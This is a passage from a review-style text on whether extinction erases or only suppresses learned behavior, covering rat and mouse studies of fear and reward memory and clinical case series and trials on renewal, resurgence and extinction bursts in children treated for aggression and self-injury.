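An and colleagues suspected that researchers had found so much inhibition because they usually stopped after one extinction session, so they gave rats up to three. After the first, neurons in the infralimbic cortex responded to the tone, and the synapses that excite intercalated cells were stronger. Both changes disappeared with further sessions, although the rats' fear stayed low. The toxin also stopped having a detectable effect. After three sessions, the 19 rats that received it froze no more than the 15 that did not.

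The researchers also measured the synapses that carry sound signals into the lateral amygdala. In brain slices from different rats at each stage, they stimulated the incoming fibers and recorded how strongly the neurons responded.

| Stage | Average response (picoamperes per microampere of stimulation) |
|---|---|
| No training | 5.28 |
| After fear learning | 8.79 |
| After one extinction session | 6.71 |
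| After two sessions | 5.63 |
| After three sessions | 4.68 |

An and colleagues propose that inhibition controls fear early in extinction and that erasure then takes over. There is good evidence that inhibition disappears, but the evidence that erasure increases is weaker. One session had already undone about 59% of the average strengthening, and the differences between one, two and three sessions were not statistically reliable.

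The toxin experiment also shows that a weakened synapse doesn't prove a memory is lost. After one session, these synapses were no longer reliably stronger than in untrained rats, yet killing intercalated cells at that stage brought fear back. Enough of the learning remained, in these synapses or elsewhere, to make the rats freeze.

An and colleagues acknowledge that fear has returned in other studies even after several extinction sessions, and they distinguish erasure in the amygdala from erasure throughout the brain. Fear memories involve other regions too, which might keep enough of the memory to produce fear or help rebuild the weakened synapses. The researchers also say that a second round of inhibition may have hidden the first.

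The synaptic weakening still seems to contribute to the loss of fear. When researchers blocked it with a peptide that stops neurons from removing certain receptors, extinction worked less well after both single and repeated sessions. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* argues that extinction changes the original memory as well as adding a new one, based on such weakening and the fact that extinguished fear usually returns only partly. The weakening is the better evidence, since inhibition could also explain a partial return.

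### Extinction after a reminder

An old memory may become vulnerable again when an animal recalls it. In 1968, Misanin, Miller and Lewis reminded rats of a feared signal and then immediately passed an electric current through their brains. The rats later showed no fear of the signal. Drugs that block protein production can have a similar effect. The usual explanation is that a reminder makes the memory unstable, so the brain has to store it again, a process called reconsolidation. Extinction while the memory is unstable might then change the original memory instead of creating a competing one.

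Monfils and colleagues tested this idea in 2009. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Retrieval-Extinction Procedures in Preventing Relapse* describes how they played rats one tone as a reminder, waited 10 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours or 24 hours, and then played 18 more tones without shocks. Fear did not return in rats with the shorter delays, even after a month, in a new place or after unsignaled shocks. Schiller and colleagues reported a similar result in people in 2010, and some of their participants still seemed protected a year later.

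The procedure is ordinary extinction with a pause added after the first presentation of the signal, and both groups receive the signal equally often. Such a small change with so large an effect would be very useful in treatment, so many laboratories tried to replicate the result.

Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, ran one of the most careful replications of Schiller's experiment. They registered their plan in advance and repeated the main conditions with 62 people in each group. On the first day, participants saw two colored squares, one of which came with a mild shock on 6 of 16 presentations. The next day, with no shocks, the reminder group saw that square once, waited ten minutes and saw it ten more times. The other group waited first and then saw it 11 times.

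On the third day, the researchers measured how much more each person sweated at the shock square than at the safe one, relative to their response to the shock. This difference had risen since the end of extinction by 0.21 in the reminder group and 0.16 in the other group, so the reminder gave no detectable protection. Four unsignaled shocks then brought back about the same amount of fear in both groups.

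Chalkia and colleagues also found that Schiller's paper had misreported how it excluded participants. A 2018 correction gave new criteria, but under those, three people in the analysis should have been left out and nine who were left out should have been included. These errors give the failed replication more weight, though they don't prove that the original result was wrong.

Other human results are mixed. *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* found that the reminder prevented fear from returning when the outcome was an unpleasant sound. *Are fear memories erasable?* found no benefit in two experiments, one with naturally frightening images and one with neutral ones. *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size* also found no benefit in nearly 70 participants, in either pupil size or sweating. Chalkia and colleagues list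 several more successes and failures, and note that both kinds of study departed from the original procedure.

The animal evidence is no stronger. Luyten and Beckers failed to replicate the effect in a preregistered study in rats. The first experiment in *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear* did not show the expected effect either. Chalkia and colleagues describe a 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto that found no reliable benefit for fear in animals, but a small-to-moderate one in people. The meta-analysis also found a large benefit for animals' memories of rewards, so the procedure may work better on those memories.

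Defenders of the procedure can reply that some reminders fail to make the memory unstable. *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* treats instability as a requirement for the effect. This could be true, but researchers need a way to measure instability before the final test. Otherwise, they could blame any failure on the reminder.

### Outcomes without their signals

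The outcome itself can also serve as the reminder. Meir Drexler, Merz and colleagues (2019) report in *Reactivation of the Unconditioned Stimulus Inhibits the Return of Fear* that using it this way reduced the return of fear in people. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that standard extinction leaves the old memory intact because it withholds the outcome.

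Their theory proposes that an animal mainly remembers how often a reward came after a particular signal, and works out from this how likely the signal is to lead to a reward:

P(signal → reward) = P(signal ← reward) × P(reward)/P(signal)

The term with the backward arrow is the share of rewards that came after the signal. Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and gets sugar water after 50 of them, and never at any other time. This share is 1 and the mouse gets half a reward per tone on average, so it expects sugar after half the tones. During standard extinction, the number of rewards per tone falls to zero, and so does the expectation. But the share stays at 1 because the mouse can update it only when a reward arrives, so the expectation can recover quickly once sugar returns.

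If the mouse instead receives 150 more rewards without the tone, only 50 of its 200 rewards have followed the tone, so the backward share falls to 0.25. When the original arrangement resumes, the mouse at first expects sugar after only 12.5% of tones. Jeong and colleagues call this retrospective extinction. The full theory updates these quantities gradually rather than counting every reward equally.

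To test this, the researchers taught mice that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar half the time, and counted their licks before the sugar was due. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar. The other heard tone A without sugar, mixed with tone B, which still led to sugar half the time. When the mice stopped licking in response to tone A, both groups heard both tones without sugar. Finally, both tones led to sugar again, and the researchers compared relearning with the original learning.

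After standard extinction, the mice licked to A again within a few trials, much faster than when they first learned, so something from the original training had survived. After retrospective extinction, they relearned A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 7 of 19 never relearned it. They still relearned B quickly, so they had not become worse at learning in general. Dopamine release in response to A also recovered quickly after standard extinction and slowly after retrospective extinction.

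Dopamine at the time of the reward seems necessary for this loss. In another experiment, the researchers used light to suppress dopamine neurons for five seconds after each reward that followed tone B. These mice later relearned A faster than control mice did. They had still drunk the sugar normally, so the reward was not enough to cause the loss without the usual dopamine response.

### Other explanations for slow relearning

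Bouton's fear experiments showed that slow relearning does not necessarily mean a memory is gone. In the new experiment, mice that heard both tones together could have learned that tone A was useless even when sugar was available. That would slow relearning of A without removing what they had first learned about it. It would also explain why some mice never relearned A, although every mouse had learned it the first time. A mouse that had completely forgotten the tone should be able to learn it as easily as it did at first.

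Jeong and colleagues ran another experiment that makes this explanation less likely. Mice first heard only tone A, without sugar, in five daily sessions and stopped licking to it. In later sessions they heard only tone B, with sugar half the time. They therefore never heard A go unrewarded in a session where B was rewarded, but they still relearned A slowly. This result is also a problem for latent-cause models, which predict that the sessions with A alone should have led the mice to infer a new situation, protecting the old memory.

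Free rewards without any tone slowed relearning of both A and B. In rats that had learned one signal for sucrose and another for food pellets, the procedure impaired recovery only for the signal paired with the reward used in the procedure. The effects also occurred with alcohol and shocks. These findings make a general loss of interest or alertness an unlikely cause. However, the effects in rats lasted through later standard extinction, whereas similar earlier experiments in pigeons had found recovery.

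The retrospective theory may reconcile these findings with reinstatement, in which a few free shocks bring fear back. In this theory, a free outcome raises the expected number of outcomes, which could restore the behavior at once, but it also weakens the association between the signal and the outcome. The first effect might dominate after a few free outcomes, and the second after many.

An experiment on the orbitofrontal cortex, in the lower part of the prefrontal cortex, shows most clearly why relearning speed alone cannot establish whether a memory was erased. Jeong and colleagues gave mice standard extinction, then suppressed this area for five seconds after each reward during relearning. The mice relearned slowly for as long as the suppression continued. According to the researchers' theory, standard extinction had left the memory intact, so the slow relearning could not mean that the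 memory was gone.

The researchers think this area helps mice estimate how often rewards now occur. In a separate experiment, they recorded about 4,000 neurons there while rewards arrived every 15 or 75 seconds on average, and some neurons responded differently at the two rates. Suppressing the area also slowed original learning, which fits the idea that it helps mice use new rewards rather than only retrieve an old memory.

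Retrospective extinction would be difficult to use as a treatment, because it could mean giving people drugs or repeating something traumatic. Jeong and colleagues report preliminary evidence that people who took cocaine in a hospital research setting used less in the following year. But those people reported their own use, and it could have fallen for other reasons.

### The problem of proving absence

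A memory may still exist even when researchers fail to recover it. For example, animals given certain drugs after a reminder seem to lose the memory, but Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019) note in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* that giving some of these drugs again before the test can bring it back. The animals may have needed to be in the same bodily state as when they first received the drug to retrieve the memory.

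A test given too soon can also miss erasure. In *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction*, rats that had extinction after a reminder were still afraid just over three hours later. That rules out immediate erasure, but not a slower process in which the memory fails to be stored again. Detecting that would require a test the next day.

The choice of which behavior to measure matters as well. Shumake and Monfils (2015), in *Assessing Fear Following Retrieval + Extinction Through Suppression of Baseline Reward Seeking*, measured both how much rats froze at a feared signal and how much it stopped them from drinking sugar water. Extinction reduced freezing far more than it restored drinking. Measuring only freezing could have missed fear that still affected the rats.

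Synaptic measurements can also miss a surviving memory, because it may be stored at synapses that nobody measured. Combining them with behavioral tests makes it less likely that both will miss it. Researchers can find a synaptic change that helps cause the behavior, show that extinction reverses it, and then block the reversal to see whether the behavior survives. If the extinguished behavior also fails to return after a delay, a move to a new place and a free outcome, any surviving memory would have to be stored elsewhere and have no visible effect in any of those tests.

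The sea slug experiments come closest to this standard, because the researchers know where much of the memory is stored and have found some of the molecules that reverse it. Strong behavioral evidence supports retrospective extinction, and experiments show that dopamine plays a causal role in it, but they did not identify the synapses that store the association. Measuring those synapses after retrospective and standard extinction would be a more direct test. If retrospective extinction erases the association, it should reverse synaptic changes that standard extinction leaves in place.

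## Clinical records of how often treated behavior returns

Clinics that treat children for aggression and self-injury usually count the behavior in every session. Researchers can use these records to check how often it returned after a therapist changed something. The records show how common renewal and resurgence are in ordinary treatment, though they contain no data on synapses.

### How researchers choose the records

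Most of these studies are consecutive case series, in which researchers include every eligible patient, however well treatment went, so they cannot pick out the successes. For example, Aggarwal, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic*, screened all 158 patients who entered one clinic between 2020 and 2023 and kept 98. The largest excluded group was 26 patients whose behavior was at least partly its own reward, as when a child bangs his head for the sensation. The rest had too little treatment, no formal test of what reinforced the behavior, or no change of context.

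The 98 patients were 2 to 27 years old, with an average age of 8, and most were autistic. Nearly all were physically aggressive, and more than half injured themselves. They came for three hours a day, five days a week, for two or three weeks.

The eligibility rules can still bias the results. In *Resurgence of Severe Challenging Behavior and Schedule Thinning*, Strohmeier, Thuman and colleagues (2025) left out patients whose treatment had not clearly worked at first and patients whose therapists had added extra help, such as other activities, to get them through schedule thinning. Some patients in the second group may have needed that help because their behavior kept coming back, in which case resurgence is more common than it appears from this series.

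A case series also lacks random assignment. Therapists decide when to change the schedule, the room or the person delivering treatment, and they often wait for a few calm sessions first.

### Resurgence during schedule thinning

Functional communication training usually starts with a therapist granting every request, which few parents could keep up at home. The therapist therefore thins the schedule, often with colored signals. Requests work while a green card is showing but not while a red one is. The therapist then gradually lengthens the red periods. Each step makes asking less effective, so it could cause resurgence.

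Briggs and colleagues (2018) examined 111 schedule-thinning steps in *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*. The steps came from 25 courses of thinning with 20 patients, some of whom needed separate courses because their behavior had more than one reinforcer. The researchers counted resurgence if the behavior was more frequent in at least one of the three sessions after a step than in any of the five sessions before it. By this rule, destructive behavior resurged after 47 of the 111 steps (42%) and at least once in 19 of the 25 courses (76%).

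The treated behavior resurged in all eight courses where it had let the child escape from demands, and in six of the nine where it had produced toys or other items. With so few courses, this difference could easily be chance. The steps also differ. A child treated for escape may have to do more work at each step, while a child treated for grabbing toys only has to wait longer.

Later series found similar rates. *Prevalence of resurgence during thinning of multiple schedules of reinforcement* (2021) reports resurgence after 97 of 239 thinning steps (41%). Mitteer, Greer and colleagues (2022), in *On the scope and characteristics of relapse when treating severe destructive behavior*, found it in 76% of 25 treatments. About a third of all changes in reinforcement or context brought the behavior back, and later changes seemed no less likely to do so than earlier ones.

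Strohmeier's group compared two ways of thinning. Resurgence occurred in 9 of 13 courses when therapists used small steps from the start, and in 15 of 25 when they tested the final schedule early and used the result to choose the next step. The gap was much wider in the group's previous study, where resurgence occurred in 16 of 18 courses with small steps and 13 of 24 with early testing. In all four sets of records, resurgence occurred in more than half of the courses.

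*Resurgence of destructive behavior following decreases in alternative reinforcement* describes two experiments in which researchers set the steps for reducing alternative reinforcement in advance instead of searching old records. In the first, five patients went through the steps in the same order, and resurgence was infrequent and often too small to matter clinically. In the second, five other patients went through the same steps in different orders, and resurgence was most common and generally largest when big cuts came early. This agrees with the laboratory finding that behavior returns more strongly when more reward is lost.

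Strohmeier and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the size of a cut and the size of the return. However, in the group with the largest cuts, therapists had partly based the cuts on how well each child coped in the early test. If the children who coped best got the biggest cuts, that could have hidden the effect of cut size. The experiment that varied the order is better evidence, although it had only ten patients.

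### Renewal after a change of person, place or task

Muething and others published the first clinical series on renewal in 2020. In 67 patients, problem behavior came back after 42% of 182 changes of person or place. Rates were lower in two series led by Falligant, one with inpatients and one with outpatients, and in a series led by Mitteer. Aggarwal and colleagues collected these results and added their own, which also covered changes of task.

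| Series | Patients | Patients with any renewal | Changes | Changes followed by renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muething | 67 | 67% | 182 | 42% |
| Falligant, inpatients | 34 | 59% | 200 | 24% |
| Falligant, outpatients | 47 | 60% | 167 | 31% |
| Mitteer and colleagues | 10 | 69% (of treatments) | 53 | 30% |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | 98 | 71% | 749 | 25% |

The percentage of patients who show renewal can be high even when the percentage of changes that cause it is low. Patients in Aggarwal's series were slightly more likely than Muething's to show renewal at least once, although each change was much less likely to cause it. Aggarwal's patients averaged almost eight changes each, while Muething's averaged fewer than three. If every change carried a 25% risk, a patient with eight changes would have a 90% chance of at least one renewal. The actual figure was 71%, partly because many patients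 had fewer than eight changes, and perhaps also because renewal happened repeatedly in some patients and never in others.

A parent wondering whether to expect any trouble during treatment needs the rate per patient, while a therapist about to introduce a new teacher needs the rate per change. The choice of rate also affects whether a replication appears to succeed. FORRT's *Prevalence of renewal of problem behavior during context changes*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, classes the inpatient series as a mixed replication of Muething's. The share of patients who showed renewal was fairly close to the original, but the share of changes that led to renewal was not.

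In Aggarwal's series, renewal followed 27% of changes of task, 25% of changes of person and 23% of changes of place. These rates were not reliably different. A change of task might be a move from reading to mathematics, or from schoolwork to folding laundry. The researchers excluded 33 occasions when two things changed at once, and the rules for earning reinforcement stayed the same throughout.

Even so, some of these returns may have been resurgence rather than renewal. If the new task was harder, a child would have finished it more slowly and earned fewer rewards, which could cause resurgence. The therapists chose tasks that each patient could already do, but nobody measured how difficult the tasks were.

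A new person might also make mistakes, such as ignoring requests or handing over the tablet for no reason, which could cause resurgence or reinstatement instead. Caregivers at the clinic practiced beforehand and got advice through an earpiece, but the researchers did not check how accurately they followed the treatment.

The series also did not separate returns to an old context from moves to a new one. For many patients, going home was an ABA change, while a different therapy room was closer to ABC. If ABA renewal is stronger than ABC renewal in patients, as it is in rats, a series with more moves back home would show more renewal for that reason alone.

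### One record, two criteria

Aggarwal and colleagues reported renewal after 25% of changes under the usual criterion and 40% under a looser one. The usual criterion, max-of-5, requires the behavior to be more frequent in at least one of the three sessions after the change than in any of the five before it. The looser criterion, mean-of-2, uses only the last two sessions before the change.

Suppose a boy's therapist hands over his sessions to his grandmother. In his last five sessions with the therapist, the boy hits 3.0, 2.2, 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2 times a minute. In his first three with his grandmother, he hits 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2 times a minute.

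This is renewal under mean-of-2, because 1.0 is above the 0.5 average of the last two sessions with the therapist, but not under max-of-5, because 1.0 is well below 3.0. Podlesnik and colleagues proposed mean-of-2, the looser criterion, for records like this one, in which the behavior was still decreasing when the context changed. The boy had almost stopped hitting, then hit five times as often with his grandmother as in his last session with the therapist. Max-of-5 doesn't detect this increase because it includes a session from before the treatment had taken full effect.

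Aggarwal and colleagues describe the looser criterion in two ways. In their introduction, they compare the new sessions with the average of the last two, but in their method they require a rate above each of those two. The boy's 1.0 meets both versions. If his worst session with his grandmother had been 0.6, it would have met only the first.

With the mean-of-2 measure, the share of patients who showed renewal at least once rose from 71% to 85%. Task changes still ranked highest of the three kinds of change, and place changes lowest.

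### Returns that would have happened anyway

Both criteria can also indicate renewal when the change has had no effect. Suppose another boy has a 20% chance of hitting in any session, before or after the change, and never hits at the same rate twice. Max-of-5 compares eight sessions, three of them after the change. There is an 83% chance that he hits in at least one of the eight, and his worst session is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it comes after the change is 0.83 × 3/8, or 31%. The version of mean-of-2 that requires a rate above each of the last two sessions compares only five sessions, so the chance is 0.67 × 3/5, or 40%.

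The new person made no difference to this boy, yet renewal would be counted under both criteria at least as often as it was in Aggarwal's patients. Real patients may hit less often than this boy, or at the same rate in several sessions, and either would lower these rates. But therapists who wait for calm sessions before making a change raise the chance that a worse session will follow. The same problem affects the figure of 42% of thinning steps in the series by Briggs and colleagues, who also compared three sessions with five.

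Applying the criteria at points where the treatment did not change would show how often they produce false positives. Without that comparison, the percentages are better read as how often a therapist should expect a bad session after a change than as how often the change caused one.

Still, many of the returns were probably real. Renewal and resurgence occur in controlled experiments with people as well as animals. In the series by Mitteer and colleagues, patients also tended to stop asking or cooperating when their destructive behavior came back. The two coincided more often than their separate frequencies would predict, which random variation in destructive behavior alone would not explain.

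### How large the returns are and how long they last

For each step with resurgence, Briggs and colleagues compared the highest rate of the behavior before the step with the highest rate after it. On average, the highest rate rose from 13% of the rate before treatment to 66%, about a fivefold increase. After 8 of the 47 steps with resurgence, the behavior was at least as frequent as it had been on average before treatment. In the 2021 series on thinning, the rate in the first session was seven times the average of the previous five. In Muething's renewal series, the rate rose threefold.

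A sevenfold rise can still be small, for example from one hit in ten minutes to seven. Strohmeier and colleagues therefore checked how often a return undid the benefit of treatment, which they defined as a reduction of at least 80% in the behavior. This happened in 47 of 66 returns (71%). Even a small return can be serious if the behavior is dangerous enough. Brown gives the example of eye gouging, where a single instance can do lasting harm.

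Aggarwal and colleagues measured size with a formula that also works when the behavior had completely stopped:

Y = log₂((B_n + 1)/(B_pre + 1))

B_n is the rate in session n after the change, and B_pre is the average rate in the five sessions before it. If a boy goes from 0.2 hits a minute to 3, Y is log₂(4/1.2), or 1.7. Y rises by 1 each time the ratio in brackets doubles. Adding 1 to both rates avoids dividing by zero but makes changes at low rates look smaller. The boy's hitting increased fifteenfold, but the ratio in the formula is only 3.3.

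By this measure, renewal was about equally strong in the first three sessions and weaker in the fourth and fifth. The method may explain part of that decline. A change counts as renewal only if the behavior increased in at least one of the first three sessions, so the next two would probably show less of it anyway. The behavior was still more frequent in the fifth session than before the change, which is better evidence of a lasting effect because that session was not used to identify renewal. But the criterion favors changes that happened to follow sessions with unusually little of the behavior, which would make later sessions look worse by comparison.

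In *Latency and persistence of renewal in an intensive outpatient clinic*, O'Brien, Pauls and colleagues (2026) used the same 749 changes to study timing. Half of the renewals began in the first session after the change. About half were over within one session, but 32% lasted three sessions or more and 12% lasted five or more. Larger returns tended to last longer. How soon a return began did not predict how large it would be or how long it would last, so a therapist who sees one calm session after a change cannot assume that any later return will be mild. Sessions lasted five minutes, so a renewal of five sessions covered only 25 minutes of observed behavior. It is hard to say how long the same return would last at home, where the day is not divided into sessions.

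### Extinction bursts

An extinction burst is a temporary rise in a behavior when its reinforcer first stops. A boy who used to get the tablet by hitting may hit harder and more often on the first day that hitting fails. Parents often hear warnings about these bursts, which may be less common than they expect. In *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995), Lerman and Iwata found bursts in 24% of 113 data sets. Bursts occurred in 36% of cases that used extinction alone and 12% of those that combined it with another procedure, such as reinforcing an alternative behavior. Muething, Cariveau and colleagues (2024), in *Descriptive characteristics of extinction bursts*, also found bursts in 24% of their 108 patients.

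Resurgence, at 76% of courses, looks about three times as common as bursts, but researchers measure the two against different baselines. A burst must exceed the behavior's highest recent rate before treatment, when it was still being reinforced. Resurgence only has to exceed the highest rate in the previous step of treatment, which is usually much lower. Suppose a boy hit up to 7 times a minute before treatment and no more than 0.2 times a minute during it. Hitting 3 times a minute after a thinning step would then count as resurgence but not as a burst.

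In 6 of Briggs and colleagues' 25 courses of thinning (24%), resurgence reached the average rate from before treatment. Bursts were equally common in the other two series, but the match is partly a coincidence, because a burst must exceed the highest rate from before treatment instead of the average. Each course of thinning also gave resurgence four or five chances to appear, while a burst usually has one, at the start of treatment.

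Briggs and colleagues suggest that there is also a real difference. When treatment starts, a child can usually get the reinforcer by asking, so extinction is easier to bear. During thinning, the child goes through longer and longer periods when neither hitting nor asking works. This would also explain why Lerman and Iwata found fewer bursts when treatment combined extinction with other procedures.

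These figures may undercount very short bursts. A child who screams for one minute and is then quiet for nine can have a fairly low average for the session.

The risk of bursts has led some researchers to recommend treatments without extinction. *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction* argues that these concerns are out of proportion to how reliably the side effects occur, and that avoiding extinction on principle could deny some patients an effective treatment. Caution is more justified when a short burst could cause an injury.

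### Lapses that fade and relapses that do not

Brown argues that behavior analysts have used "relapse" for two problems that need different responses. After a lapse, such as most cases of renewal or resurgence, the therapist should usually continue the same treatment, because the behavior will fade again. After a relapse, continuing may not help, because what reinforces the behavior or how well the treatment works has changed. Nearly all the research is on lapses, which are easier to study because they tend to appear while the patient is still at the clinic.

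Brown's clearest example of a relapse comes from Ricketts and Goza's *A 4-year follow-up of treatment of self-injury*. Treatment reduced one person's severe self-injury by 99.9%, and it stayed very low for 32 months. The self-injury then rose abruptly and remained high for the next 12 months, although the treatment continued as before. The clinicians concluded that the treatment no longer worked. Brown suggests that the person may have become used to a punishing stimulus.

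If so, the treatment had been suppressing the self-injury for almost three years, with no sign of this in the counts. But this is a single case, and a new cause could also have produced the increase. The case does show that a long period of success is weak evidence that the original learning is gone, especially when treatment continued throughout.

The distinction is harder to use while the behavior is happening, because a therapist can only be sure that a return was a lapse after it has faded. The claim that continued treatment cures lapses is also partly circular, since a return that outlasted the treatment would not be called a lapse. The case series provide some independent support for the claim, because whenever the behavior resurged in the courses that Briggs and colleagues studied, it later declined. However, their patients were working with highly trained therapists.

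To tell the two apart, Brown recommends watching caregivers carry out the treatment several times. If they are making mistakes, the clinician should correct these first and see whether the behavior declines. If they are making none and the behavior still happens often, the clinician should look for a new reinforcer or consider another treatment. A recent move, holiday or change of school would make a lapse more likely.

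### Caregivers and readmission

A caregiver can turn a lapse into a relapse by reinforcing it. If a boy hits his grandmother on her first day with him and she gives him the tablet, he may go on hitting long after she has become familiar. Brown claims that when other people provide the reinforcer, a lapse can become a relapse only if someone makes such an error. That is plausible, but the clinical series follow each change for only a few sessions, too few to test it.

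Brown describes a study by Lerman and others of four patients who had to be readmitted after their caregivers reported a prolonged return of severe behavior. The researchers tested again for what was reinforcing the behavior. For one patient, the result was the same as before, and the original treatment worked again. Brown infers that the caregivers had stopped following it. The tests for the other three gave no clear answer, and the researchers suspected that the behavior now served a different purpose.

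In a larger study by Brown's group, about 20% of 22 readmitted patients had developed a new reason for the behavior. For example, a child treated for hitting to get attention might start school, hit when a teacher gives him difficult work, and be excused from it, even if his parents are still following the treatment correctly. He has learned that hitting gets him out of work, which he may never have known before. His hitting looks like the old problem returning, but it is weak evidence of whether treatment removed what he had learned about attention.

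Readmission records cannot show how common relapse is, because they leave out patients who relapsed and never came back to the clinic, as well as everyone who stayed well. A long follow-up of a whole group would be more informative, but it also needs good records of treatment. An abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club describes 95 people with severe self-injury, of whom 71% still had a serious problem seven years later. This was not a treatment study, so some of them may never have stopped injuring themselves.

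### Behavior that provides its own reward

A therapist can tell a grandmother not to hand over the tablet, but usually cannot withhold the sensation a child gets from banging his head. Renewal also occurs with behavior that produces its own reward in this way, and Brown describes a case series by Falligant and others in which about two-thirds of the patients showed it. In studies of such behavior, the increase did not always fade in an orderly way. Brown suggests that these lapses may be more likely to become relapses because each instance of the behavior can produce its own reward.

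Smoking is similar. In a hypothetical example that Brown takes from Bouton, someone who has quit enters a bar and smokes. The bar prompts the first cigarette, and drinking there adds more of the old cues, so one cigarette can lead to others even if nobody else makes a mistake. This suggests why continuing the same treatment may work less well against a lapse in smoking than against a lapse in hitting.

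Addiction researchers already distinguish lapses from relapses when they measure results. In a study of treatment for opioid use, Greenwald defined a lapse as the first use after a period of abstinence and a relapse as a return to regular use. A trial that recorded only lapses would miss the benefit of a treatment that did little to prevent them but prevented most relapses.

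## Trials of ways to keep treated behavior from returning

Clinical records can show that a behavior came back after a change, but researchers need an experiment to find out whether a different treatment would have prevented this. In the usual clinical test, therapists treat the behavior successfully and then stop rewarding the child's requests for a few sessions, similar to what happens at home when a parent is on the phone or the tablet's battery is dead. Neither hitting nor asking works during these sessions, and the researchers count how often the child hits.

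Researchers can compare two versions of a treatment in the same child, so that differences between children don't affect the comparison. They run the versions side by side, one in a room with yellow lights and posters and the other in a room with blue ones. The colors help the child tell the rooms apart, and each room has its own baseline, treatment and test. However, what the child learns in one room may carry over to the other, which would make the two versions look more alike than they are.

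### Four changes tested in children

Fisher and colleagues (2018) tested momentum theory with four children by making three changes at once: they reinforced the target behavior less often before treatment, reinforced requests less often during treatment, and made treatment longer. Three later studies tested the changes one at a time. *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of the four studies and added three new children.

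The procedures were nearly the same throughout. In baseline, destructive behavior usually produced about 20 seconds of whatever normally reinforced it, such as a toy or a break from work. This might be available every 20 seconds on average on a rich schedule and every 90 seconds on a lean one. For requests during treatment, the averages might be 4 seconds on a rich schedule and 72 on a lean one. Longer treatments had three times as many sessions. Therapists moved on to the test only after the behavior had fallen substantially in both rooms, typically by at least 85%.

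Mitteer and colleagues left out three of the 24 children, who showed little or no resurgence in either room. Their data could not help determine which version worked better, but leaving them out makes the results a poor guide to how often children relapse. For the other 21, the researchers used the first three test sessions in each room, because some children had many more sessions than others and resurgence tends to fade.

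They first divided the rate of destructive behavior in each test session by its average rate in the last five baseline sessions in the same room. They then compared the two rooms:

reduction in resurgence = 1 − (changed version / standard version)

For example, three-year-old Corey received all three changes in one room. His behavior returned to 0.11 of its baseline rate there and to 0.59 in the other room, a reduction of 81%. The researchers then repeated the comparison using responses per minute. The table shows how many children had less resurgence with the changed version.

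| Change | As a proportion of baseline | In responses per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Target reinforced less often in baseline | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Requests reinforced less often in treatment | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Three times as many treatment sessions | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All three changes | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Mitteer and colleagues considered the groups too small for statistical tests. If a change had no effect, so that each child was equally likely to do better or worse with it, at least four of six children would still do better about a third of the time, and all six would do better only once in 64 times. By that standard, two of the changes look promising in the first column and none in the second.

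Reinforcing requests less often had the worst results. One child had 59% less resurgence with it, but the other two had about 2 and 2.5 times as much. Results from only three children don't show that reinforcing requests less often is harmful, but they give therapists no reason to do it.

### Why the two measures disagree

Owen, a 15-year-old boy whose destructive behavior got him out of work, had a lean baseline schedule in one room and a rich one in the other. When his requests stopped working, he averaged 11 destructive responses a minute in the lean room and 9.8 in the rich room, so by that measure the lean schedule seems to have made things slightly worse. But as a proportion of baseline, his destructive behavior resurged much less in the lean room.

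Both results can be true because Owen's baseline rates differed between rooms. Mitteer and colleagues chose him as an example because his proportional reduction was closest to his group's median of 67%. A reduction of about that size would mean that his baseline rate was roughly three times as high in the lean room.

In a simpler, invented example, a boy hits 12 times a minute during a lean baseline in one room and 4 times a minute during a rich baseline in another. After treatment, he hits 4 times a minute in tests in both rooms. His mother would see no difference between the tests, but his hitting has returned to a third of its baseline rate in the first room and to its full baseline rate in the second.

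A lean schedule may raise the baseline rate partly because the child spends more time without the toy. If he gets the toy for 20 seconds at a time, he can have it for about half the session when the average wait between turns is 20 seconds, but for less than a fifth when it is 90 seconds.

The two measures sometimes agree. Erica, a 16-year-old girl, received all three changes in one room, where her baseline rate was slightly higher than in the other. In the test, she averaged 1 destructive response a minute in that room and 5.5 in the other, so she clearly did better with the changes by either measure.

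For children with a lean baseline, the median reduction fell from 67% to 10% when the researchers used responses per minute. For all three changes together, it fell from 64% to 32%. The other two groups had similar baseline schedules in both rooms, so the choice of measure did not change how many of those children improved.

Proportion of baseline is a reasonable measure for testing momentum theory, which predicts how far behavior will return relative to its earlier rate. But it is a poor guide to safety when the treatment being tested also raises that earlier rate. Mitteer and colleagues think the benefits are probably not entirely an artifact of the measure, since some children also improved in responses per minute. That is a fair conclusion about the combined treatment, but with the lean baseline three of six children improved, which is what one would expect if it had no effect.

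The lean baseline could also be dangerous for a child who injures himself, because children averaged 6.3 destructive responses a minute under it. And it cannot change what happened before the child came to the clinic, when his family may have reinforced the behavior for years. Even if it works, it does so by limiting what the child learns just before treatment, not by weakening what he had already learned.

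The combined treatment is harder to interpret because no group tested the changes in pairs. In the 2018 study, the children also received a free reinforcer about every 200 seconds during the test. The researchers later dropped these free reinforcers because they could have caused reinstatement.

### Longer treatment

Longer treatment did not consistently reduce resurgence in these studies, although it should if extinction gradually removes the old learning. In the treatment-length group, resurgence as a proportion of baseline was 35% to 82% lower after the longer treatment for four children, but 32% and 61% higher for the other two. Mitteer and colleagues also describe a follow-up by Greer and others that tried a much wider range of treatment lengths and still found no consistent effect. In a review of 40 clinical cases, Laureano and others found only a weak and statistically unreliable relationship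 between time in treatment and the size of resurgence.

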